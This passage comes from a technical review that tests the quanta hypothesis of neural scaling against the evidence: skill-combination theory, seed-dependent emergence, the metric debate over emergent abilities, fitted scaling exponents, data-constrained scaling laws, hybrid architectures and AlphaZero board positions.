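The parameter exponents are within 6% of the predictions, though the points scatter around the fitted lines. For the largest alpha, training became unstable late on, so the fit uses earlier checkpoints for some widths. The data exponents are much less convincing because the slope kept changing within the fitted range. With the largest alpha, it was nearly four times as steep in the earlier half as in the later one. These fits are too loose to distinguish the quanta model from the Domino model, under which the exponent would be alpha itself. Minniti and colleagues also chose the puzzles' frequencies to give the desired alpha, so the experiment tests the step from frequencies to loss, but not whether natural prerequisites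 would produce such frequencies. They acknowledge that a scaling curve alone cannot establish an underlying partial order.

### Competence at combinations

If text often calls for several skills at once, a language model has to handle combinations it has never seen. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask what a falling loss implies about such combinations. They take the scaling laws as given rather than modeling training. These laws imply that ten times the parameters and ten times the data cut the reducible loss roughly in half.

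They assume that some unknown process produces each piece of text by drawing several skills at random and writing something that takes all of them to understand. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands the text. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person is certain that the councilmen feared violence, so if a model is split evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators, its entire loss of one bit is reducible.

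The key assumption is that a model's average loss on such questions is within a factor of about 1.1 of its reducible loss on ordinary text. Arora and Goyal call this Cloze Sufficiency, after the fill-in-the-gap tests used in schools. It lets them draw conclusions about understanding from loss. They prove a looser connection for an artificial question, which asks whether the next word is on one list or another, but they do not prove the assumption for natural questions.

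Competence at a skill is then the share of questions that the model gets right on text that needs the skill, and competence at a pair of skills is the share it gets right on text that needs both. Suppose every piece of text needs four skills, and the model answers 90% of the questions correctly. Each piece counts towards the scores of four single skills and six pairs, so if skills and pairs are weighted by how often they occur, both averages must be 90%. Arora and Goyal still have to rule out that the errors are concentrated in a large minority of skills or pairs. Because the process draws skills at random, they can use the theory of random graphs to limit this concentration, and they find that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

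With 10,000 skills there are more than 400 trillion possible sets of four, too many for any training corpus to contain. A model that is competent at even a tenth of them must handle sets that were not in its training data. Arora and Goyal use this to argue against the "stochastic parrots" view that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text.

However, the theory doesn't explain where this ability comes from. The ability follows from the scaling law, which concerns loss on new text, and the assumption that new text consists mostly of new combinations. If a small number of combinations made up most of what people write, a model could reach a low loss by learning those and still do poorly on the rare ones. The argument therefore depends on random mixing as much as on Cloze Sufficiency. Researchers can also test models directly on unusual combinations, and *What do Language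 Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which skills appear during pretraining, cites work that does so.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes a stricter form of dependence. It arranges skills in levels, and a model acquires a skill only when it has learned all of the skill's prerequisites on the level below and at least one concept that goes with it. Suppose a skill has five prerequisites, and the model has each one independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of having all five rises from 3% to 59%. Gradual progress on one level therefore produces a late and fairly sudden rise on the next, and the effect compounds with each further level.

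This seems to contradict Arora and Goyal, for whom combinations of skills hardly lag behind single skills, mostly because they define competence at a single skill differently. They measure it on text that also requires other skills, so the score already includes failures due to those skills. A test that isolated one skill would give higher scores, and combinations would then seem to lag.

### Hierarchy in the data itself

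The link between rare skills and power laws can also fail when the data have several levels. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial text generated by a simple grammar. A class label at the top turns into a pair of hidden symbols, each of these turns into another pair, and so on down to the tokens. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol can turn into any of m different pairs. On one level, some of these rules are much more common than others, with the kth most common having a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1).

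A network receives only the tokens as input, but two pairs of tokens that come from the same hidden symbol are related in the same way to the label and to tokens elsewhere in the text. With enough data, a network can detect this similarity, treat the two pairs as equivalent, and repeat the process one level up. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the network learns a rule as soon as the rule's statistical effects can be distinguished from noise.

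When the task is to name the class label, the error eventually falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). Hutter found the same exponent for a learner that only memorizes, although memorizing would be useless here because the same text almost never occurs twice. The hierarchy determines how many examples are needed before the power law begins. With three levels, 25 symbols per level and 25 rules per symbol, it takes about 15,600 examples, and each further level multiplies that number by 25. In experiments with image-style networks, the measured curves agreed well with these predictions.

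When the task is to predict the last token, as in a language model, the frequencies of the rules drop out of the exponent. The network improves by using text that is further and further away, which means working out the hierarchy to a greater depth. Distant tokens are only weakly correlated, and each additional level takes m² times as much data. In return, it cuts the remaining reducible loss by a factor of v/m. With 32 symbols and 8 rules per symbol, 64 times the data divides the loss by 4, and since 4 is the cube root of 64, the exponent is 1/3. In general,

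$$\alpha_D=\frac{\log(v/m)}{2\log m}.$$

Alpha doesn't appear in this formula. Rare rules still take more data to learn, but that affects only the details of the curve and the floor it approaches. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with transformers on data with four levels. The exponent was the same when all rules were equally common, when their frequencies followed power laws of various steepness, and when each symbol had only one rule on the lowest level.

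This is a more serious problem for the quanta model than reordering the list would be. The data contain separate rules with power-law frequencies, and networks learn the common ones first, as the quanta model requires, but the scaling exponent has another source. If language resembles this grammar, one can't infer alpha from a language model's scaling curve, even if its skills do follow a power law. It is an open question how closely language resembles the grammar, because all the trees in the artificial data have the same shape, no rule depends on context, and only one level has unequal frequencies. Cagnetta and colleagues believe the result would hold if more levels had unequal frequencies.

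### Shared parts and shortcuts

In the basic quanta model, removing one skill from a network would spoil only the predictions that use it directly. When several skills rely on the same one, removing it impairs them all. For example, if a network solves the 16-bit puzzle by combining four smaller parities, losing any one of the four reduces its accuracy on the puzzle to chance. Such a network is still made of skills, but only some of them form a loose collection, mostly specialized skills that no other skill builds on.

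In the parent and child experiments, networks trained on the same puzzles either built up from the parents or learned the children directly, depending on which were more common in the training data. Learning a parent first doesn't prove that a network reuses it, because the parent may simply have been easier to learn. Minniti and colleagues avoid claiming that their networks use a parent's answer to solve the child puzzles.

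Physical overlap between two skills does not settle whether one depends on the other, because skills can be entangled in a network's neurons without either being part of the other. *On the creation of narrow AI* also describes networks that learned two families of puzzles with no positions in common. The experimenters removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one family's composite puzzle recoverable. A little further training then often restored part of the other family's composite puzzle too, though in some networks the two separated cleanly.

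## Do language models learn in steps?

Unlike the parity puzzles, ordinary text comes without a list of skills, so researchers have to look for steps in the loss on single tokens, in test scores, or in the order in which abilities appear.

### Seven models, one token at a time

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues measured how well language models predict individual tokens. They used seven Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens of text and differ mainly in size. The seven range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into numbers and back. The researchers ran each model on about 10 million tokens of unseen text and recorded its loss on every token.

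The exponent of 0.083 comes from a line fitted to the average loss of the six smaller models. The fit excludes the largest model because it did not fall on the line. Six points are a weak test of a power law, especially with a seventh excluded, although the exponent is close to the 0.076 reported by Kaplan and colleagues.

These losses don't form two separate groups, but that counts against only the simplest version of the theory. Even a perfect predictor would have higher loss on some tokens than on others, and this variation alone could make two groups look like one.

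Following one token from model to model avoids the problem because the token's loss floor stays the same. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as it does on a parity puzzle, and on others it declined smoothly. More typically it improved at several sizes. But the seven models span a factor of about 340 in size, so neighbouring models differ by a factor of about 2.6 on average, and an apparent jump could be a decline spread over that whole gap.

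### More than one quantum per token

Michaud and colleagues explain the gradual curves by supposing that most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several quanta each reduce the loss on them. For example, a token's loss might start at seven bits, with each of six quanta removing one bit. If networks acquire the six quanta at six different sizes, the loss falls in six steps, which look like a steady slope to someone comparing seven models. Likewise, performance on a whole task improves steadily if the relevant quanta lie far apart in the quanta sequence, and abruptly if the task needs only one quantum or several that lie close together.

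This explanation fits almost any falling curve, because it attributes an abrupt drop to one quantum and a gradual decline to many. Such curves therefore can't count against the theory. Michaud also worries that the idea of polygenic tokens protects the theory from refutation. The 2023 paper acknowledges that sorting tokens into monogenic and polygenic ones already assumes that quanta exist.

A real test would need an independent count of the quanta behind each token before anyone looks at the curves. Tokens with fewer quanta should then have sharper curves. Michaud and colleagues find quanta by clustering tokens by their gradients, but this method can't supply the count because it puts each token in a single cluster.

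### Jumps that depend on the seed

A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, which include the starting parameter values and usually the order of the examples. The 2023 study had one run per model size, and Michaud and colleagues warned that some sharp drops might be noise. In 2026, Michaud checked this with several seeds and found that many of the apparent drops depended on the seed. A drop that appears in only some runs can't mark a fixed size at which networks acquire a skill.

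Learning may still happen in steps. The 2023 paper suggested averaging the loss over seeds to see whether it still jumped, but the average can change smoothly even when individual runs jump. Suppose every run either has a skill, with a loss of zero, or lacks it, with a loss of one bit. If the share of runs with the skill rises from 10% to 50% to 90% as models grow, the average loss falls smoothly from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1 bits, although no run has a loss between zero and one bit. One has to look at how the losses are distributed across separate runs.

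Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied several tasks in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. For one, they trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. A researcher who trained only one model per size could therefore see either gradual or sudden improvement as size increased, depending on the seeds.

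Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the skill. Beyond that point the share of successful runs grew gradually, and success became the most common outcome only in larger networks. To check that the scoring method had not created the two clusters, they also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes continuously as predictions improve, and the clusters remained.

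Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so they took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, and gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random values. Then they trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster of runs still scored near zero, while another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher. At the 10% mixture, losses on the exam questions also clustered, whereas the distribution of losses on the training data had a single smooth peak. The runs therefore did show an all-or-nothing skill, but it was mostly the skill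 of answering in the right format, and the networks had lost part of what they knew rather than starting from nothing.

Another experiment doesn't fit well with the assumption that networks learn skills in a common order. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, for example changing "My unicorn does move" to "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based only on word order. Most six-layer networks applied the grammatical rule to every test sentence, but some applied the word-order rule and got them all wrong. Counting quanta can't distinguish networks that have learned competing rules.

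The broad course of training seems to vary less than these cases suggest. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites a 2025 release of 50 more Pythia runs, in which the phases of learning were consistent across seeds and model sizes.

### Scores that exaggerate jumps

Many well-known examples of emergence are jumps in test scores, not in the loss on single tokens. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an L-digit answer right with probability p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the independence is only approximate.

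In the invented example below, the loss on each digit halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger.

| Relative size | Loss per digit (bits) | One digit right | Average wrong digits out of five | All five right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 3.8 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 71% | 1.5 | 18% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 84% | 0.8 | 42% | 18% |
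| 10,000 | 0.125 | 92% | 0.4 | 65% | 42% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily over the whole range. But the share of ten-digit answers that are completely correct stays near zero until the model is 100 times larger, then rises rapidly. Small tests make the contrast stronger. The smallest model gets one five-digit answer in a thousand right, so on a 100-question test it would score zero about nine times out of ten.

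Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. As the models grew, exact-match scores rose sharply, but the number of token edits needed to correct the same answers fell smoothly. On a larger set of test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none.

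Rescoring the LaMDA models' multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, made the jumps disappear. But the GPT-3 comparison had only four models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. A curve through four such widely spaced points can look smooth even if there is a step between them. Having few models can just as easily exaggerate a step, as it can with the seven Pythia models.

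An all-or-nothing score can be reasonable. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post on the dispute, points out that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require getting a whole series of steps right. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90%. That jump in usefulness is real even if the model improved gradually, so it isn't evidence for or against quanta.

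A more damaging objection to Schaeffer and colleagues is that a smooth measure may not track the ability being studied. The 2022 paper that gave emergent abilities their usual definition also examined the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers. As models grew, the probabilities of the right and wrong options both rose slowly, and they separated only when training used a little over 10^22 arithmetic operations. The paper's explanation was that larger models make less extreme predictions, so very low probabilities become rarer for every option.

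Suppose that a small model gives each of four options a probability of 1% and spreads the rest over other tokens, while a larger model gives each option 20%. The loss on the right option falls from 6.6 to 2.3 bits, but only because the larger model has learned to put more probability on all four options. It still doesn't favor the right one. In such a case, accuracy measures the skill of choosing the right option better than the loss does. The 2022 result therefore weakens the inference from smooth loss to smooth learning, but it doesn't prove that there was a jump, because models might also learn to separate right from wrong options gradually.

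*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that changing the metric doesn't always remove the effect. It plots results on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, against pretraining loss instead of model size. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve noticeably only when the loss fell below a certain value. This is evidence of a threshold, though progress beyond it can still be gradual. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, while others persist, with training runs that use different random seeds falling into separate clusters.

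The metric dispute is only a limited problem for the quantization model, because the theory concerns loss and the Pythia curves already use it. But the dispute removes much of the evidence that sudden abilities are common in language models, one of the two facts the theory was meant to explain.

### Splitting the loss on one token

If most tokens are polygenic, one option is to separate the contributions to a single token's loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) do this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* with a method called POLCA, which follows one model through training instead of comparing models of different sizes.

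Each training step moves the parameters a short distance. That movement can be split into movements along separate directions, each a fixed combination of parameters. For a single token x and a direction b, the change in loss due to movement along b is approximately

$$\Delta L_b(x)\approx\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle ,$$

where θ_t is the set of parameter values at time t. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is the distance moved along b. If the parameters move 0.1 along a direction where the slope is −2 bits per unit, that movement lowers the loss by 0.2 bits. If they also move 0.1 along another direction where the slope is +0.5, the loss rises by 0.05 bits. The total loss shows only a fall of 0.15.

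Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature and sum the changes over training, which gives each token a separate curve for each direction. They choose directions in which the loss has the most curvature at various points in training, and discard any along which the average loss does not fall. They then group tokens whose curves have a similar shape along the same direction, assuming these tokens rely on the same skill.

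They first tried POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves sorted the output digits by position, because the network learns the positions at different times, but it did not pick out the digits that needed a carry. Only 51% of the tokens in its best cluster involved a carry, compared with 97% for POLCA and 79% for a similar method that assigns changes in loss to single parameters.

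The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because it clusters the tokens again for every direction and so has more clusters from which to pick the best one. Even so, one cluster along the second direction was about 90% carries, which would be surprising if it happened by chance.

The language experiment used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of 26 directions along which the average loss fell, 22 had at least one cluster of predictions with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them but rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. At other times the reverse happened. Such interference can't occur in the basic quanta model, where learning one quantum never makes another prediction worse.

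Many of the curves for single directions changed noticeably while the ordinary loss stayed smooth. In the addition task, 35.5% of POLCA's clusters had what Kangaslahti and colleagues call a hidden breakthrough, one that began after the average loss had levelled off. None of the clusters based on ordinary loss had one. The researchers conclude that a breakthrough suggests a naturally discrete concept, which a model either knows or does not, "with little middle ground".

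That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. The method dates a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a moment. The count therefore shows that some learning happened late, but not that it was sudden. Gradual theories also predict contributions with different timing, since a kernel method learns some modes long before others. And a chosen direction may mix several concepts, as Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge. For small models, the study does establish that a smooth loss on a token can hide several kinds of learning with different timing. This makes the polygenic explanation more plausible, and the study offers a way to test it without relying on the shape of the total loss. Applying the method to larger models would require a way to choose directions that takes less computation, and probably fewer snapshots of training.

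### A shared order of learning

Under the quanta hypothesis, well-trained networks also learn skills in a common order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests this with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. For example, one simple task might be to put "run" into its "-ing" form and another to write a word in capitals, while the matching composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". The study takes about 20 snapshots of each model during its first trillion training tokens, or fewer if training ended sooner, and counts a task as having emerged at the first snapshot in which accuracy passes a threshold.

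With a threshold of 80%, the order of emergence was similar across models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, followed by simple operations on letters, then changes of word form, then translation and other tasks that need outside knowledge. The paper's text reports nine models, but the main result covers ten, since the correlation table lists ten and ten models make 45 pairs. An appendix with other definitions of emergence compares 36 pairs, which matches nine models.

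*What do Language Models Learn and When?* also reports that in 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components, as expected. In 19 cases it emerged before only one component, and in three it emerged before both. The 71% is well above chance, because a composite would emerge last only a third of the time if it and its two components emerged in random order without ties.

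But part of this ordering comes from the scoring. Suppose a model can put a word into its "-ing" form 85% of the time and capitalize a word 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, it does both correctly only 72% of the time. The composite task then passes the 80% threshold later than its parts, even if the network never needed to learn the parts first. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed apparent jumps to this same multiplication.

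The agreement between models also depends on how emergence is defined. In the comparison of 36 pairs, an absolute threshold of 50% accuracy gave a mean correlation of 0.86. A relative threshold, set at half of each model's own best score on the task, gave 0.53, and one set at 80% of the best score gave 0.50. The paper's explanation is that a weak model can pass a relative threshold early without being any good at the task. That is reasonable, but absolute thresholds are also biased, because they rank tasks partly by how well models eventually do on them, and tasks that a model never learned share last place. Some of the agreement therefore shows only that models find the same tasks hard, not that they learn tasks in the same order.

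The study doesn't measure how often each skill helps with ordinary text, so it can't show that frequency of use determines the order in which models learn skills. Amber and Crystal are models from the same project, but Amber was trained mainly on natural language, while Crystal's training data lean towards computer code. They still learn the skills in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that either the basic skills in these tasks are about equally common in both kinds of data, or something other than frequency, such as difficulty, strongly affects the order.

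The researchers could also predict the learning curve of a composite task they had left out, using the curves of tasks that produced similar internal activity in the model. On average, the predictions accounted for about 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the mean error in predicted accuracy grew by 13.5 percentage points, so composite tasks have something in common that their parts don't capture. The study was not designed to measure how sharply any skill emerges, and a shared order is compatible with skills that build up slowly, each starting later than the last.

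### A weaker hypothesis

Much of this evidence fits a weaker version of the quanta hypothesis better than the original. In this version, networks still learn many largely separate skills in a roughly similar order. But some skills appear abruptly while others build up gradually, and the point at which a skill starts to work can vary between training runs.

The weaker version still predicts the scaling law, which does not depend on jumps. It no longer predicts that a monogenic token's loss should drop at the same model size in every run, which was the simplest way to distinguish the quanta theory from theories of gradual approximation. Support for it therefore depends more on whether the predicted exponents match the measured ones and whether anyone can find the separate skills inside a network.

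## Do the predicted exponents and forecasts hold?

The quanta derivation gets the parameter exponent and the data exponent from the same alpha, so anyone who has measured one can work out the other:

$$\alpha_D=\frac{\alpha_N}{1+\alpha_N}.$$

A data exponent as large as the parameter exponent would count against the theory. We can check this without a list of skills or evidence of sudden jumps.

### Eight pairs of exponents

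The skill-quantum model predicts a data exponent of 0.076/1.076, or 0.071, from Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076, but they measured 0.095. This mismatch is weak evidence against the model because their fits had no loss floor, and adding one would raise both exponents by unknown amounts.

The large 2022 study did include a loss floor in its fit. From its parameter exponent of 0.34, the skill-quantum model predicts a data exponent of 0.25. The study reported 0.28, which is closer to 0.25 than to the 0.34 expected if the two exponents were equal. Michaud and colleagues noted this in a survey of published exponents, but judged them too messy overall to support or contradict their model.

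The refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* reverses that result. The 2022 team's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. With that corrected, the exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02, but the quanta relation predicts 0.26 for data. The refit uses 240 results recovered from the colours of points in a published figure, and it leaves out five runs with very little data for their size. Still, the gap between 0.26 and 0.37 is too large to blame on noise from these weaknesses.

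The same conflict appears in how model size should grow with computation. The quanta model and Nam and colleagues' calculation both imply that the best model size grows as computation to the power 1/(2+α), which is 0.43 when α is 0.35. The refit gives a power of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and equal exponents for parameters and data would give 0.5.

Newer fits scatter in both directions. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared transformers with recurrent networks and with hybrids of the two. Recurrent networks process a text in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary. They trained each design at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss at five amounts of data per size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* fitted exponents to two sets of models trained repeatedly on a small amount of text.

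| Fit | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Fitted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, 2020, no floor | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Transformers, 2022, as first fitted | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| The same runs, refitted in 2024 | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Transformers, 2026 | 0.252 | 0.201 | 0.213 |
| Hybrids, 2026 | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.219 |
| Recurrent networks, 2026 | 0.183 | 0.155 | 0.227 |
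| Repeated text, first set, 2026 | 0.517 | 0.341 | 0.292 |
| Repeated text, second set, 2026 | 1.155 | 0.536 | 0.459 |

The 2026 transformers come close to the prediction, but all three of Merrill and colleagues' fits are too uncertain to distinguish the quanta relation from equal data and parameter exponents. The data exponents are below the prediction for the two sets with repeated text and above it for the other six fits. Michaud and colleagues also found low exponents for training time, measuring 0.037 to 0.06 along the training runs of Pythia models, where their parameter exponent of 0.083 predicts 0.077. That comparison may be unfair to the theory, because a snapshot taken midway through a run usually has a higher loss than a run planned to end there.

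### Which assumption is at fault

The 2024 refit counts against the basic model as a whole, including its assumptions that every quantum needs the same number of parameters and the same number of examples. Neither assumption is essential to the idea of separate skills. Suppose the k-th quantum needs a number of parameters proportional to k^γ. The first n quanta together then need a number proportional to n^(1+γ), and the parameter exponent drops from α to α/(1+γ), while the data exponent stays the same. Setting α to 0.58 and γ to 0.66 reproduces the refit exactly. With those values, the thousandth quantum would need about 21 times as many parameters as the tenth, which is not absurd if rare skills tend to be complicated.

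Learning time could also explain the mismatch. If the time to learn a skill grows more slowly than 1/p_k, the curve for data seen once becomes steeper. In the parity experiments, learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81, which would raise the predicted exponent for the refit from 0.26 to 0.32. Matching 0.37 would require a power of about −0.71. The Domino model, which predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps, fits the refit without adjustment.

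The datasets with repeated text need the opposite correction, in which rarer quanta require more examples. Once the capacity and the number of examples a quantum needs can both vary with its rank, the theory can match nearly any pair of exponents, so comparing exponents no longer tests it. A test would require measuring how much capacity rare quanta take up before looking at the scaling curves. The theories of gradual approximation that predict equal exponents do better on the refit and have fewer constants to adjust, though they also fail on the repeated text.

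All of these comparisons also assume that the fitted exponents describe how loss falls when only one resource is scarce. All the exponents except the 2020 measurements come from a formula that adds a parameter term to a data term, but the quanta model implies a different formula.

### When parameters and data are both scarce

In the basic model, the number of quanta a network learns is limited by either its size or its data, whichever limit is lower. This implies that a larger network can never make up for missing data, but in practice it can to some extent.

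The additive formula allows this trade, but because its two terms are separate, it predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a tiny model as for a huge one. A tiny model should gain less, since it has little room to store what it could learn from the extra text.

A law that follows the quanta reasoning softens the switch between the two limits. Instead of taking the smaller number of quanta, it adds the reciprocals of the two numbers:

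$$\frac{1}{n}\approx\frac{A}{N}+\frac{B}{D^{1/(1+\alpha)}} .$$

The reducible loss is proportional to n^−α, so, with the constant absorbed into A and B,

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N}+\frac{B}{D^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent now sits outside the sum, and the benefit of extra data depends on model size. With unlimited data the formula reduces to N^−α, and with unlimited parameters to D^(−α/(1+α)), as in the separate derivations. For example, suppose a network has enough parameters for a million quanta and enough data for a million. Under the strict limit it learns a million, and doubling its parameters changes nothing. Under the smooth law it learns 500,000, and doubling its parameters raises this to about 667,000. If α is 0.35, this increase lowers the reducible loss by about 10%.

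*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested this "Quanta" law on models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained with repeated passes over 100, 200, 300 or 400 million tokens. The researchers tuned the training settings, including the number of passes, for every combination of model size and training set size. The gap in loss between small and large training sets did widen as models grew, contrary to the additive formula.

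They also proposed a variant called SoftQ, with one more constant, ρ, that sets how sharply the scarcer resource takes over:

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}}+\frac{B}{D^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}.$$

Setting ρ to 1 gives the Quanta law, and a very large ρ gives the strict limit. The other formula in the comparison, from 2023, gives less weight to repeated text and surplus parameters. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in predicted loss, for models whose losses were mostly around 3. For the held-out column, the researchers fitted each formula to the three smaller training sets and predicted losses for the 400-million-token set.

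| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 results | Held-out results | Another group's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Discounted repetition | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law has the fewest constants and roughly halves the additive formula's error on the first set of models. This is good evidence that parameters and data interact, at least for small models trained repeatedly on the same text. It is weaker evidence for quanta, because the comparison doesn't include a formula that couples them but lets their exponents vary freely, like the one Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020. Without such a formula, we can't tell whether the improvement comes from the coupling or from the Quanta law's relation between the exponents.

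The fitted values of alpha are also inconsistent. In the Quanta law, alpha is 0.14 for the first group's models and 0.50 for the second group's, and in SoftQ it is 0.14 and 0.59. Both groups drew their text from the same collection, so alpha should hardly change if it describes how often text requires different skills. It probably changes because the fits can't separate alpha from the floor. In SoftQ, the fitted floor is 0.31 for the first group's models and 2.44 for the second group's. When the researchers left out the largest training sets, the fitted floor fell to almost zero, which would mean that text is perfectly predictable.

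The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of models. Fitted to the same 20 results, the additive formula gives a parameter exponent of 0.52 and SoftQ gives 0.14. Over such a narrow range of sizes, a curve can fit very well and still constrain alpha only weakly.

### What a better architecture changes

Merrill and colleagues used the quanta model to explain why hybrid networks, which combine attention with recurrent layers, should predict text better in general. In a standard transformer, attention looks up earlier tokens but has trouble with tasks that require updating a record step by step, such as tracking the values of variables through a program. Recurrent layers can do this, but their fixed-size summary makes them poor at recalling long lists. A hybrid can do both, and can also solve some problems that neither design can solve alone. But few passages of ordinary text look like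 those problems, so it isn't obvious why solving them would improve prediction in general.

They answer that a network spends too many resources on skills it can't represent neatly. Suppose that each quantum has a probability ε of being "inexpressible" in a given design. An expressible quantum takes C parameters. An inexpressible one takes a larger number, C′, because the network has to approximate it with something like a long table of cases. The average number of parameters per quantum is then C + ε(C′ − C), and a network with N parameters learns N divided by that average. If 10% of quanta are inexpressible and each takes 20 times as many parameters as an expressible one, the average is 2.9C. A design that could express all of them would reach the same loss with about a third of the parameters. If it used the freed parameters to learn more skills, most of those would be skills that the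 old design could already express.

The argument for data is similar, except that the network needs more examples to learn each inexpressible quantum. In both cases, a better design lowers the constant in front of the power law but does not change the exponent, which depends only on how often text uses each skill. If a network can never fully learn inexpressible quanta, the loss floor is also higher.

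The measurements partly fit this. Merrill and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in exponents between designs. When they set all the exponents to 0.22 and refitted the constants, the data constant was 12% lower for hybrids (83.7) than for transformers (94.9), and the 95% intervals did not overlap. At that exponent, the difference means that a transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data as a hybrid to bring the data term down to the same level. In a larger comparison, a hybrid with 7 billion parameters matched a similar transformer's score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer training tokens.

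However, the uncertainty is so wide that "no clear difference in exponents" is an easy prediction to satisfy, and the surface theory also expects the exponent to depend mainly on the data. Setting both exponents to 0.22 contradicts the quanta relation, under which a parameter exponent of 0.22 goes with a data exponent of 0.18. Merrill and colleagues also found that a version of the recurrent layer that theorists consider less expressive scaled about as well as the full version, which does not fit the explanation well. They acknowledge this, and warn against taking the model's precise numbers too seriously. The quanta model offers a plausible reason why a special ability could free resources for everything else, but they did not measure ε or check which skills the hybrid learned sooner.

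### Board positions in place of skills

Researchers can measure frequency more directly in board games, by counting how often each position occurs. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents of many sizes on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers. They used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns a game by playing against itself and uses a tree search to choose its moves.

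The frequency of a position fell roughly as its rank to the power −0.8 to −1.0, and random play produced a similar law. Every game begins at the same position and branches from there, so early positions recur often while most later ones are rare. In the quanta convention this power is −(α+1), which puts α between −0.2 and 0, where the scaling formula no longer works. Positions therefore can't be treated directly as quanta, and Neumann and Gros use them only as a rough proxy.

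As the quanta model predicts, the networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common positions in Connect Four are the hard ones. Common positions come early, with most of the game still to play, and an exact solver took exponentially longer on them. Frequency therefore mattered more than difficulty in this case. But the loss rose smoothly from common positions to rare ones, whereas the basic model predicts a sudden jump after the last skill the network had the capacity to learn.

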